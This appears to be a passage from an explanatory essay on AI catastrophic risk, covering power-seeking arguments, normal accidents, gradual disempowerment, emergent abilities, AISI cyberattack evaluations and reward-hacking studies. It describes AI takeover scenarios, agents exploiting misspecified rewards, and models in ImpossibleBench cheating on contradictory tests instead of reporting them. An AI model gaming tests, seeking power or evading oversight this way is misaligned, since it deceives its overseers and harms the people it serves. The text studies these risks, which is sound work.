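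Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied to Soares's post with rough estimates. He guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion, and that keeping the Earth habitable might delay its expansion by a month. People would readily spend a trillionth of their resources, about $100 a year for all of humanity, on things they barely care about. He argued that a superintelligent system with even a tiny concern for people would therefore leave them alive. In the river example, a small weight was not enough because water was scarce and the fish needed a twentieth of it, whereas sparing humanity would take a far smaller share of the AI's resources.

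Christiano still thought that an AI takeover had about an even chance of killing billions of people, but he considered conflict a more likely cause than complete indifference. AI systems at war with each other might rush to seize everything they could, and a weak AI system might kill people because it had no safer way to stop them from resisting. Soares replied that his post was only about a system with no concern for people at all. He thinks giving an AI even a little of the right kind of concern is almost as hard as solving alignment entirely.

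Shulman (2010) observed in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* that an AI has less reason to start a fight it could lose. If cooperating gets it 40 per cent of what it wants, winning gets it everything and losing gets it nothing, then fighting is the better choice only when its chance of winning is above 40 per cent. Christiano's worry about weak systems is mostly about what they would do after fighting had started.

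### Whether real systems have such goals

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals but thinks very little follows from this. His June 2026 paper separates three claims that people often confuse. The first is that power would help an AI achieve its goals. The second, which is stronger, is that the AI would pursue power. The argument that AI threatens humanity with extinction or permanent disempowerment needs a third, much stronger claim, that many AIs would pursue power to that extreme. Thorstad says money would help him with many things, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

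Misalignment, the standard way to fill the gap, could lead to disempowerment only if it were severe. The system would have to care far too little about what happens to people, or care about something else so much that it outweighs them. A system that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned, but it would be very unlikely to take over the world as a result. Thorstad finds no example of misalignment that is close to severe enough. One agent, which lost points for every dry tomato plant it could see, put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. Those were simple systems, and he expects such mistakes to become rarer and milder as systems learn from a wider range of situations. He also asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was superintelligent and had the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, and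 it refused to consider giving everyone tumours.

GPT-4o's answer shows that Russell's machine poorly represents how a language model interprets a request. But the answer is weak evidence about what a later model would do with real tools and a deadline, since a model can describe the right action in a conversation and still act differently when it has a task to finish.

In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove mathematically that most goals give an agent reason to seek power. Their proof depends on counting outcomes. For example, an agent might be able either to let its owner switch it off, which leads to a single outcome, or to walk through a door that leads to any of three others. If all four outcomes are equally likely to be the one its goal ranks highest, being switched off is best in one case out of four. With 99 outcomes behind the door, it is best in one case out of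 100. So for most possible goals, an agent does better by staying on and keeping its options open.

Thorstad replies by replacing the off switch with a door to "Dreamland", a place the agent can never leave, where it can do a vast number of harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland offers more outcomes than the rest of the world, the same proof implies that most agents would go in, and the danger would be easy to prevent. A critic might answer that a clever agent would treat Dreamland as not much different from being switched off. If so, counting outcomes is not a good guide to what an agent would do. Thorstad adds that he could help an old woman across the road, or rob, blackmail or murder her, and that having more harmful options doesn't make him more likely to choose one.

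He is right that the theorem says little about trained systems, because training does not choose goals at random. Bales and colleagues, crediting the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, similarly argue that whether power would help with most possible goals matters less than whether it would help with the goals real systems will have. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon go further, arguing that any AI with the kind of general intelligence needed to threaten humanity could also examine its own goals and improve them. Bales and colleagues reply that many intelligent people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without examining and improving their goals.

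A more practical objection is that today's models don't maximise anything. A language model first learns by imitating human writing, so its goals, if it has any, should resemble human ones. In the same AI Frontiers commentary, Peter Salib and his co-authors find it hard to imagine a modern chatbot counting paperclips until it had used up the world. But developers of reasoning models add a second stage of training, which rewards long chains of reasoning that reach correct answers. Similar training produced AlphaZero, a program that plays board games in ways that people sometimes cannot understand. Salib and his co-authors think this stage could make a model's goals less like human ones. They also doubt that human-like goals would be safe, because people compete for scarce resources and fight wars over them.

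Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) gives a different reason for doubting Omohundro's robot. A chess program searches among chess moves, and its goal has no meaning outside that search, so it cannot decide to steal a computer. This explains well why chess programs don't stop people from closing them, but it doesn't apply to an agent with a command line, whose possible actions include copying files, renting servers and changing the settings of the machine it runs on.

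Critics have most weakened the claim that almost any goal leads a capable system to seize the world, but a serious disaster is possible even if that claim is false. If an agent manages a country's insulin supply and its objective leaves out patients in remote villages, people could die without the agent seeking power. It would only have to optimize hard for a measure while controlling something the measure omits, and act faster than anyone could intervene. Thorstad concedes that developers will sometimes reward the wrong thing without noticing, and no part of his argument rules this case out.

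### Normal accidents

The river system works exactly as its designer built it, whereas in most disasters something breaks. The sociologist Charles Perrow began his book *Normal Accidents* (1984) with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A control room light showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Because of a misleading reading on another instrument, they also thought the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. Together these faults destroyed the reactor, though none was especially serious on its own.

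Perrow thought that two features made such accidents unavoidable in some systems. *Interactive complexity* means that parts can affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see or quickly understand. *Tight coupling* means that steps follow one another quickly and in a fixed order, so there is no time to stop a fault from spreading and no spare part or alternative route to contain it.

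A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a problem such as a mix-up over exam rooms can usually wait. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow expected it to have "normal" accidents sooner or later, by which he meant accidents that come from the nature of the system, not frequent ones. He thought no organisation could fully prepare for them, because complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires drilled responses under central control.

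Extra safeguards may not help, because each safeguard is another part that can fail. A system of 100 parts has 4,950 pairs that might affect each other, and a new alarm adds 100 more. The Fermi reactor near Detroit partly melted in 1966 after a metal plate that its builders had added late in construction for safety broke loose and blocked the coolant.

Safeguards also change how people behave. Say an engineer who reviews an AI agent's work catches 95 of every 100 dangerous actions. Her company adds an automatic monitor that catches 90 of them and passes the rest to her. If she stayed just as careful, one dangerous action in 200 would get through. But if she comes to rely on the monitor and catches only four of the ten it misses, six of every 100 get through, compared with five before the monitor was added.

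AI agents are complex in Perrow's sense, because they make up their plans as they go, use combinations of tools that nobody has tested together, and read text written by strangers. Some research suggests that their errors may also vary from run to run, which would make rehearsals less informative. Testing each part separately is a poor defence against faults that arise when the parts interact. This counts against Shah and colleagues' expectation that ordinary safety engineering will deal with most AI mistakes.

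Coupling is more a matter of choice. An agent that can delete a company's database in a second is tightly coupled to it, but delaying every deletion by a day loosens the coupling and gives somebody time to notice. Wiener had already warned in 1960 that people may not know when to turn off a machine that works faster than they can follow. Perrow's theory gives a company good reason to slow its agents down or keep their actions reversible before it adds a third monitor.

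A system that makes fewer mistakes than people can still cause worse accidents. The Oxford philosopher Adam Bales makes this point in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025) about AI that underpins connected systems, where one failure can bring down everything at once. For example, human operators in 100 towns might each cause one power cut a year. An AI system running all 100 grids might fail only once in ten years, but cut power to every town at the same time. Counting each town separately, the average would fall from 100 power cuts a year to ten. But a hospital that used to send its patients to the next town during a power cut could no longer do so, because that town would have no power either.

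The theory also fits agents badly in some respects. An agent that finds one route blocked may try another, which a valve does not do, so a barrier that would stop a fault in a pipe may only redirect an agent. Other differences make software easier to manage, since engineers can copy a software system, run it thousands of times in a simulation and restore it from a backup, and they can do none of this with a reactor.

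Critics object that Perrow gave no way to measure complexity or coupling, which makes it easy to call a system complex after it has failed. Perrow himself thought accidents of this kind were rare and that most accidents had a simpler cause, such as one broken part.

Some organisations run dangerous systems for years with hardly any serious accidents. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others at Berkeley studied several of them, including American aircraft carriers and air traffic control. On a carrier, aircraft land on a short, crowded deck among fuel and weapons, and many of the crew are very young and inexperienced. The researchers credited the safety record to constant training, overlapping checks, and authority that passes to whoever knows most in an emergency, whatever their rank. In one story from this research, a seaman reported that he had lost a tool on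 the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. His superiors sent the airborne aircraft to land elsewhere, and later praised him for reporting the loss.

Hendrycks and colleagues take this side when they recommend a strong safety culture, audits and several layers of defence for AI companies. They also describe a near-disaster that supports both theories, because an additional human check prevented a nuclear war but was there by luck. In October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American warships dropped small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. The submarine was out of radio contact, a broken ventilator had pushed the temperature inside to about 60 degrees Celsius, and the crew did not know whether a war had started. The captain and the political officer agreed to fire a nuclear torpedo, which would have been enough on any other submarine in those waters.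 But Vasili Arkhipov, the commander of the flotilla, happened to be aboard and talked the captain out of it.

An AI company would find it difficult to copy the safety practices of an aircraft carrier. Carrier crews have decades of experience with equipment that changes slowly, and they can stop flights when something seems wrong. An AI company may replace its main model several times a year, and what its staff learned about the old model may not apply to the new one. The Berkeley research suggests that careful organisations can do better than Perrow expected, but the organisations it describes had far more time to practise.

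### Harm with no faulty part

Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe objected in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) to sorting all AI harms into misuse and accidents. Both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, when somebody misused the system or it malfunctioned. A technology can also cause harm by changing the situation in which people make decisions. If AI gets better at finding missile submarines, for example, a country that fears losing its missiles in a surprise attack has a reason to fire them early. The detection system works as intended and nobody has misused it, but war has become more likely. Harm of this kind is called *structural*. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell later classified AI risks by who, if anybody, is accountable for them.

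Christiano's essay *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) describes how such harm could grow slowly. AI is good at improving whatever people can measure, but much of what they value is hard to measure. Reported crimes, for example, are easier to count than actual crimes, so an AI system might help a police force reduce reports without making anyone safer. As such systems take over more decisions, the world gets worse even though the measured results improve, and people gradually lose the ability to understand or change what is happening. In the essay's other scenario, which is much closer to Bostrom's argument, training produces systems that seek influence.

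Bales gives everyday examples of the measurement problem. A government that wants economic growth may favour a highly polluting industry that leaves people no better off. A researcher can raise his citation count by publishing errors, because other researchers will cite his papers when they correct them. This happens without AI, but Bales expects AI to make it worse, because AI would pursue the measures more competently and on a larger scale, and fewer of the people making decisions would care about what the measures were meant to represent.

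*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) makes the more ambitious argument that societies serve people because their institutions need them. States need taxpayers and soldiers, companies need workers and customers, and culture needs people to make it and pass it on. This gives people some influence over institutions, which weakens if AI does more and more of the work, even if every AI system is obedient. For example, a general strike would cost a government much less if it raised most of its money from data centres rather than from taxes on wages.

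This meets the safeguard test for a change in kind. Ordinary people have long been protected by being needed, and that protection could fail once machines do a large enough share of the work. Whether it fails depends more on how widely AI systems are used than on how clever any one of them is.

In Bales's own model, AI causes several kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, accidents and unemployment, which make one another much worse until the combined damage is catastrophic. He assumes that no single person, company or government dominates the world, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI has limitless ambitions like the paperclip machine's. Even under these assumptions, he thinks AI could plausibly lead to an *existential catastrophe*, meaning human extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential.

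The middle step does most of the work, and a small calculation shows how it could happen. Imagine that a country's emergency services can deal with 100 serious incidents a month. AI-assisted cyberattacks cause 70, and failures of automated systems cause 60. The country could cope with either on its own. Together they leave 30 incidents a month that nobody deals with, and some of those will cause more. Bales describes four ways in which AI could reduce a society's ability to respond:

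- Unemployment and inequality cause unrest, which weakens the state.
- Repeated emergencies use up money, staff and patience, as Covid did in British hospitals.
- Rich people can buy protection from the damage, so those with most power have less reason to repair it.
- Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what is wrong.

He sees three routes from there to catastrophe. Power could become concentrated in very few hands, perhaps permanently. Control could pass to a mass of competing AI systems that no person directs. Or an AI could take over much more easily because society had already given its machines weapons and authority. The first route involves no hostile machine, but it may well involve people who use AI to gain power.

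Narayanan and Kapoor would object that people decide how much power each AI system gets, and will have years to change their minds. Bales replies that people do not make this decision together. If a bank that lets AI approve loans in minutes takes customers from every bank that keeps human reviewers, each bank has a reason to drop its reviewers, even if all of them would prefer a rule requiring everyone to keep them. Governments sometimes impose such rules, as they did with seat belts, but Bales doubts that they would manage to in a society that had already lost much of its ability to act. Here his conclusion depends heavily on the earlier steps of his argument.

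Another objection is that obedient, intelligent AI advisers might help people see the danger and organise against it. An AI that told millions of voters how they were losing influence could be the best defence against losing it. But an adviser that serves one client may also tell him he will do better by getting ahead of everyone else.

Bales openly sets aside most of AI's possible benefits, such as helping defenders more than attackers or making governments more competent, because he wants to know how things could go badly wrong. He claims only that the danger is plausible enough to deserve study, and his argument supports that. It cannot show that such a catastrophe is likely, since that would require weighing the benefits he leaves out. Structural theories are also hard to test, because almost any bad trend in a society that uses AI seems to fit them, and most such trends began before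 AI arrived.

### How researchers divide the probability

Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett published a survey of AI safety and governance researchers in 2021 that covered several of these scenarios. Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimated how likely each explanation was. The options were a takeover by a single superintelligent system, each of Christiano's two scenarios, a war that AI had made more likely or worse, deliberate misuse, and anything else.

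No scenario came out clearly ahead. The respondents disagreed a good deal with one another, and most had little confidence in their own answers. Even though they studied catastrophic risk for a living, they saw a hostile superintelligence as only one of several possibilities, and they took seriously a slow failure in which no system is hostile.

The survey's format may account for some of that spread. A respondent who has no idea and divides the probability evenly among six options gives each about 17 per cent. If the survey had split misuse into biological, chemical and digital attacks, the total might well have been higher. The respondents had also chosen to work on AI risk, and they were asked to assume a catastrophe, so their answers don't show how likely one is.

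In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues instead asked a much larger group of AI researchers how much concern each scenario on a list deserved. The spread of false information ranked highest. A scenario can deserve concern because it is likely, would be terrible or has already begun, so we cannot tell from the results whether opinion on the causes of a catastrophe has changed since 2021.

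## Measurements of whether abilities appear suddenly

Steinhardt's argument that larger models will bring surprises relies on a few abilities that seemed to appear suddenly. In 2022 two groups collected many more such cases, and in 2023 a third group argued that most of the jumps came from how the tests were scored. All three groups studied what models can do, so finding out whether more capable models also misbehave more requires different experiments.

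### Smooth loss, abrupt skills

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text. Its *loss* is a penalty that is larger when the model gives the correct piece a lower probability. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) showed that this loss falls regularly as developers add computation, data and adjustable settings. A developer can therefore predict the next model's loss fairly accurately before paying to train it.

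Individual skills improved much less steadily. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1 per cent of the time. The version with 13 billion managed 8 per cent, and the version with 175 billion managed 80 per cent. DeepMind's Gopher showed a similar pattern on a multiple-choice exam where guessing earns 25 per cent. Every version below 6 billion parameters scored under 30 per cent, and the full model, with 280 billion, scored 60 per cent. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to forecast than any one day. They warned that harmful abilities might appear just as abruptly.

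*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of abilities that it calls emergent, meaning that smaller models lack them, larger models have them, and nobody could have predicted them by extending the trend from the smaller models. The size at which an ability appeared varied between model families. Simple arithmetic, for example, appeared at 13 billion parameters in GPT-3 but at 68 billion in Google's LaMDA.

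One of their cases shows how experts can be misled when scores stay flat as models grow. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test about the meanings of words in context, and its makers suggested that the model's basic design might be the cause. Google later built PaLM without the changes they had proposed. PaLM failed the test at 62 billion parameters but passed it at 540 billion.

### Marking that hides progress

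Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that a smooth improvement in a model can produce a sharp jump in its score. Many tests give credit only if every part of an answer is right. If each of *n* steps succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole task succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ.

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing 32 steps | Longest task with at least an even chance |
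|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 6 steps |
| 95% | 19% | 13 steps |
| 99% | 72% | 68 steps |

Raising the success rate on each step from 90 to 99 per cent would look like modest progress on a one-step test, but it makes completing a 32-step task about 21 times as likely.

The GPT-3 results climb much more steadily when converted to accuracy on single digits. If a sum has a four-digit answer and gets credit only when all four digits are right, scores of 1, 8 and 80 per cent on whole answers correspond to about 32, 53 and 95 per cent on single digits.

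Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether abilities appear suddenly by marking the same GPT-3 answers in two ways. When an answer had to match exactly, ability at long sums seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. When they counted how many corrections each answer needed, it improved gradually. They also set many more problems, because a short test can miss a weak ability. A model that gets one answer in a thousand right will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times in ten. On this longer test, even the smallest GPT-3 model did better than chance.

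Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests that supplied many of the published examples of sudden jumps. More than 92 per cent of the claimed jumps involved one of two scoring methods. One required an exact match, and the other gave credit on a multiple-choice question only if the model rated the correct option most likely. The 92 per cent figure would mean less if most of the tests used those two methods anyway. The better evidence comes from LaMDA, whose jumps disappeared when the researchers scored it by the probability it gave to the correct option.

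Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection that scoring methods create the jumps. On six tasks, they found that small models' loss was already improving while their test scores stayed flat. But they thought scoring was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice questions, which don't require a long answer to be entirely correct. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice scoring also has a threshold. With two options, a model goes from no credit to full credit when the probability it assigns to the correct one rises from 49 to 51 per cent.

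The paper claims only that *some* reported jumps are mirages, and it explicitly allows that models may have real ones. Schaeffer made a stronger claim in an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, where he said the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

Later work suggests that this was too strong. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking a claimed jump by trying other metrics and prompts, separating results for easy and hard questions, and looking for a new mechanism inside the model. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the objection to all-or-nothing marking. It still reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once, though only in small models.

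Chance also produces jumps that better marking cannot remove. Developers start training from random values, and *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes models of the same size that differ only in those values. On many tasks, each model either solves the problem reliably or fails completely, and the share that succeed rises with size. If two in ten small models can do a task and eight in ten larger ones can, the average rises from 20 to 80 per cent, although no single model is partly able to do it. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, counts this among the discontinuities that remain under continuous metrics. In practice, a developer that can afford to train its largest model only once sees one of these chance outcomes rather than the average.

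### When the steps are not independent

Schaeffer and colleagues admit that their assumption of independence is false. Agents can notice and repair mistakes, which can matter as much as avoiding them. An agent that gets 90 per cent of steps right and repairs half of its errors in effect gets 95 per cent right, so it completes 32 steps 19 per cent of the time instead of 3 per cent. If it repairs nine errors in ten, it completes them 72 per cent of the time. A developer could therefore cause a jump by training a model to check its work, without making it better at single steps.

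Errors can also make later errors more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each, then asked them to keep a running total as the researchers named one word after another. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 per cent chance of still being right after 15 turns. A model that got each step right 99 per cent of the time would have had an 86 per cent chance.

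To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. The more errors the history contained, the more the model made at turn 100. Larger models lasted longer overall, but the effect persisted. Models that reason in text before answering did not show it, and they could also complete far more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 could not manage four without reasoning, while R1, its reasoning version, managed over 100 and GPT-5 over 2,100. Reasoning before answering increased the length of task models could complete by much more than the formula would suggest from their accuracy on single steps.

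Researchers have also looked for this pattern in realistic work. METR, which tests AI agents, measures an agent's *time horizon*, the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the agent completes half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's results roughly fitted a constant risk of failure for each minute of human work. On that model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance at a one-hour task has a 25% chance at a two-hour task. Ord took this as a sign that agents were bad at recovering from mistakes. People's success rates fell more slowly as tasks got longer, perhaps because people recover better.

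If an agent's risk of failure stayed constant throughout a task, its horizon for 80 per cent success should be about a third of its horizon for 50 per cent. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) puts it at between a quarter and a sixth. Ord changed his mind after further analysis by Gus Hamilton, and *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* gives his conclusion that an agent's risk of failure falls as it gets further into a task.

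Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, replies that the curves cannot show this, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. If an agent never fails on half of its tasks and has a 10 per cent chance of failing at each step on the rest, about 33 per cent of all attempts fail in the first ten steps, but only 17 per cent of the remainder fail in the next ten. The risk seems to halve, although it has not changed on any task. Repeated attempts at the same task can help to show whether the risk falls during a task or the tasks only differ in difficulty. In METR's older data, Zhao's analysis counts against a falling risk for the five leading models, given assumptions that the data cannot confirm. In the newer data, the answer depends on how METR obtained the human times.

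The formula still describes the general shape fairly well. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared three types of curve in 36 combinations of model and task. A constant rate of decay fitted best in 28 of them. In the others, strong models stayed almost perfect up to some length and then dropped sharply, which makes testing an agent only on short jobs more misleading.

### Harm without partial credit

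Schaeffer and colleagues recommend continuous measures mainly because they make forecasts more accurate. But many harms are all-or-nothing. For example, an attacker who gets halfway through a company's network may not yet control any important machine. An all-or-nothing score correctly measures whether such a harm has become possible, though it hides progress towards it.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a simulated company network to test AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had completed 16 steps on average and had never finished. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished in three of its ten attempts, the first model to do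 so. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in six of ten attempts. The newer version also completed a second simulated attack, on an industrial system, which the earlier version had failed to complete.

Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and Mythos Preview 22, which is a solid improvement. Completed attacks rose from none to three in ten, which is a new ability. If every step were equally hard and the first failure ended an attempt, those averages would correspond to success rates of about 95.3 and 97.6 per cent per step. At those rates, Opus 4.6 would finish 22 per cent of its attempts and Mythos Preview 46 per cent. Both finished less often. With ten attempts each, this could be bad luck, or a few steps may be much harder than the others and stop most attempts.

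Opus 4.6 may already have had some chance of success, since even a model that finishes one attempt in five will fail ten times in a row about one time in ten. The average number of steps completed was a better indicator of later progress than the number of completed attacks. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which covers seven earlier models, found that performance also rose steadily each time the computation spent on an attempt was multiplied, with no sign of levelling off.

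The simulated network had no defenders, and models weren't penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore doesn't claim that Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system. Even a small chance of detection at each step greatly reduces the chance of completing a long attack. If an attacker succeeds at 99 per cent of steps but has a 5 per cent chance of getting caught at each one, the chance of completing all 32 falls from 72 to 14 per cent. But an attacker who can keep trying doesn't need a high success rate. With a 3 per cent chance per attempt, 50 independent attempts give about a 78 per cent chance of at least one success. Running more copies of a model could therefore make a successful attack likely well before the model becomes reliable.

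A gradualist could object that some of a country's networks take five steps to breach and others take 100, so as models improve, networks would become vulnerable one after another and the national total of successful attacks would rise smoothly. This is a good reason not to expect a sudden crime wave. The argument is weaker for targets such as a national power grid, because there are too few similar targets for sudden changes to average out. By the jump test, the danger to a particular target can change suddenly even if the model's skill at each step improves gradually.

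### Forecasting from loss and from smaller models

If jumps are partly an effect of thresholds, researchers should be able to predict some of them by tracking the quantity that approaches the threshold, most obviously loss. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reviews evidence that abilities track loss more closely than they track the number of parameters, and that they often appear once loss falls below a certain value. Since developers can predict loss, they could in principle predict when a model will cross that value. In work the review covers, Brandfonbrener and colleagues used models' loss on one set of texts to predict loss on another, for models trained with up to about 20 times as much computation.

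Nobody knows the threshold for a task until some model has crossed it. Other researchers have worked around this by giving small models extra training on the task. The ability then appears at a smaller size, and they use the results to estimate when it would appear without the extra training. The method works only for tasks that someone has already chosen to study.

Models also learn skills in a fairly regular order. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, recorded when different models reached a fixed accuracy on a range of tasks. The order was similar across 45 pairs of models, with a correlation of 0.81, and models usually learned a combined skill after the simpler skills that made it up. Liu and colleagues also used the models' internal workings to predict much of the progress on simple combined tasks that they had not yet tested. If this holds for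 dangerous abilities, a developer could test for the component skills of a cyberattack and get a warning before a model can carry out a complete attack.

The most precise forecasts so far concern very small models. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) covers 30 small language models of identical design that learned to continue a repeated pattern, each at a slightly different moment. A simpler mechanism, which looks back at the previous word, must form before this ability does. When it formed predicted almost perfectly the order in which the models would gain the ability, typically with about 15 per cent of the training still to go before the ability appeared. The training loss predicted this order equally well but gave almost no advance notice.

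A further experiment showed how such an alarm can fail. It used an artificial language in which looking back at the previous word was useful for its own sake. The mechanism formed in ten models that could not acquire the ability, and the simple alarm went off for all ten. A stricter rule that checked for more of the mechanism gave no false alarms. Researchers can apply such rules only to abilities whose parts they understand, and nobody has a comparable list of parts for planning an attack on a company.

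### Steady trends with breaks in them

Broad measures of the leading models mostly show steady growth. In METR's 2025 data, the time horizon doubled about every seven months at both the 50 and 80 per cent success rates. AISI looked only at models since late 2024 and found that METR's 80 per cent horizon had doubled every 4.2 months. Progress had become faster but still followed a fairly regular curve.

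Sinha and colleagues use arithmetic to explain how an agent's horizon can keep doubling while its progress on single steps seems to slow almost to nothing. An agent that gets 99 per cent of steps right has an even chance of completing about 69 in a row without an error. At 99.5 per cent accuracy the number rises to 138, and at 99.75 per cent to 277. Each doubling requires a smaller improvement in accuracy than the last, so a developer who looked only at short tests might conclude that progress was ending.

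AISI's cyber results fit a steady trend less well. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber task that models could complete with 80 per cent reliability was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI says it cannot yet tell whether these results are an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

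Some tests had also become too easy to measure further progress. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest narrow cyber tasks every time, so the results couldn't show how much longer a task it could handle. When models score near the maximum, a large gap between them can look small. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found this problem in early comparisons between GPT-5.5 and the later version of Mythos Preview. Both scored near the maximum on many older tests, but harder tests later revealed a large difference in their ability to develop exploits for software flaws.

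Averages over many tasks are therefore the most predictable part of AI progress, though even they can break from their trend within a few months. It is much harder to predict when a model will first complete a particular task. In February 2026 AISI had a good estimate of how fast cyber ability was growing, but could not predict from it that a model would finish the 32-step attack two months later. Tasks that nobody has thought to test have no trend to extend. Ganguli and colleagues gave the example of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3. Its makers had only set out to build a storyteller, but players found that the right prompts could get it to discuss any subject they liked, using abilities the model already had.

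## Experiments on harmful shortcuts as models become more capable

Tests of ability cannot show how a model will use its abilities, so researchers build situations in which breaking a rule is the easiest way to get a good result. They ask for nothing harmful and count how often the model breaks the rule anyway. Repeating the test with weaker and stronger models shows whether the shortcuts become more common, rarer or just different as models become more capable.

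### Agents with a slightly wrong reward

Steinhardt's one example of bad behaviour that began abruptly came from his own research. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents in four simulations: road traffic, a city's response to Covid, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and an Atari game about flying a plane. They wrote nine *proxy rewards*, measures close to what they wanted but slightly wrong. Each agent learned from a proxy, and the researchers then scored it on the *true reward*, which measured what they actually wanted. They also varied the size of the agents' networks, by a factor of a hundred in some simulations and up to ten thousand in others.

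With five of the nine proxies, larger agents did worse on the true reward. In four of those five, the true reward fell suddenly because agents above a certain size switched to a different strategy.

The clearest case involved cars joining a motorway. The agent controlled some of the cars and was rewarded for the average speed of all traffic, although the researchers wanted short journeys. Smaller agents learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger agents stopped their own cars on the slip road and never merged. Suppose 19 cars are on the motorway and one is waiting to join. If it merges and everyone slows to 50 miles per hour, the average is 50. If it stays where it is and the other 19 drive at 60, the average is 57, so the agent gets a higher reward even though the waiting car never completes its journey.

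All-or-nothing scoring cannot explain this jump, because journey time is a continuous measure. But a car can only join the traffic or stay out of it, so a slight improvement in the agent's search for high rewards can switch it from one to the other.

The result is narrower than it first looks. Three of the four sudden changes came from the traffic simulator. The other came from the Covid simulation, where the proxy left out political cost. The larger agent imposed restrictions earlier than the smaller one and kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as worse because the public might not accept restrictions before clear signs of infection, but a health minister might well prefer the larger agent's policy. In the Atari game, larger agents flew better and usually did well on both measures.

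Still, a designer would have had little warning. The proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated in most cases, so comparing them would have seemed reassuring.

These agents were small networks that learned a single task from scratch. They had no information that passengers want to arrive, so they fall below negligence on the ladder of intent. A language model can read instructions, so researchers can test whether it will obey a rule that makes its target harder to reach.

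### Targets that conflict with rules

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) is a simple version of this experiment in programming. The researchers took existing coding problems and changed the automatic tests to contradict the written description. For example, the description might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while one test requires it to reject 7. They told models to follow the description, to stop and report any flawed test, and not to change the tests. An honest model would therefore always fail, so any pass meant that the model being tested had cheated.

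Zhong and colleagues tested eight models and found that the more capable ones generally cheated more, although Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and weaker Claude Sonnet 3.7. GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of tasks based on real software projects when one test was wrong, and on 54 per cent when two tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained problems with one wrong test, it cheated on 2.9 per cent.

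Part of the link between capability and cheating comes from how cheating is measured. A model is counted as cheating only if the cheat works, so a weak model that tries a difficult cheat and fails will look honest.

Wording also made a great difference on short problems with contradictory tests, where GPT-5 cheated 92 per cent of the time under the loosest instructions and 1 per cent under the strictest. On the larger projects, stricter wording only reduced the rate from 66 to 54 per cent. Giving the model a way to stop and ask for human help worked better, reducing GPT-5's rate from 54 to 9 per cent and that of o3, another OpenAI model, from 49 to 12, though it did much less for Claude Opus 4.1. A model that cheats when its only alternative is to fail may therefore behave quite well if it can hand the problem to someone else.

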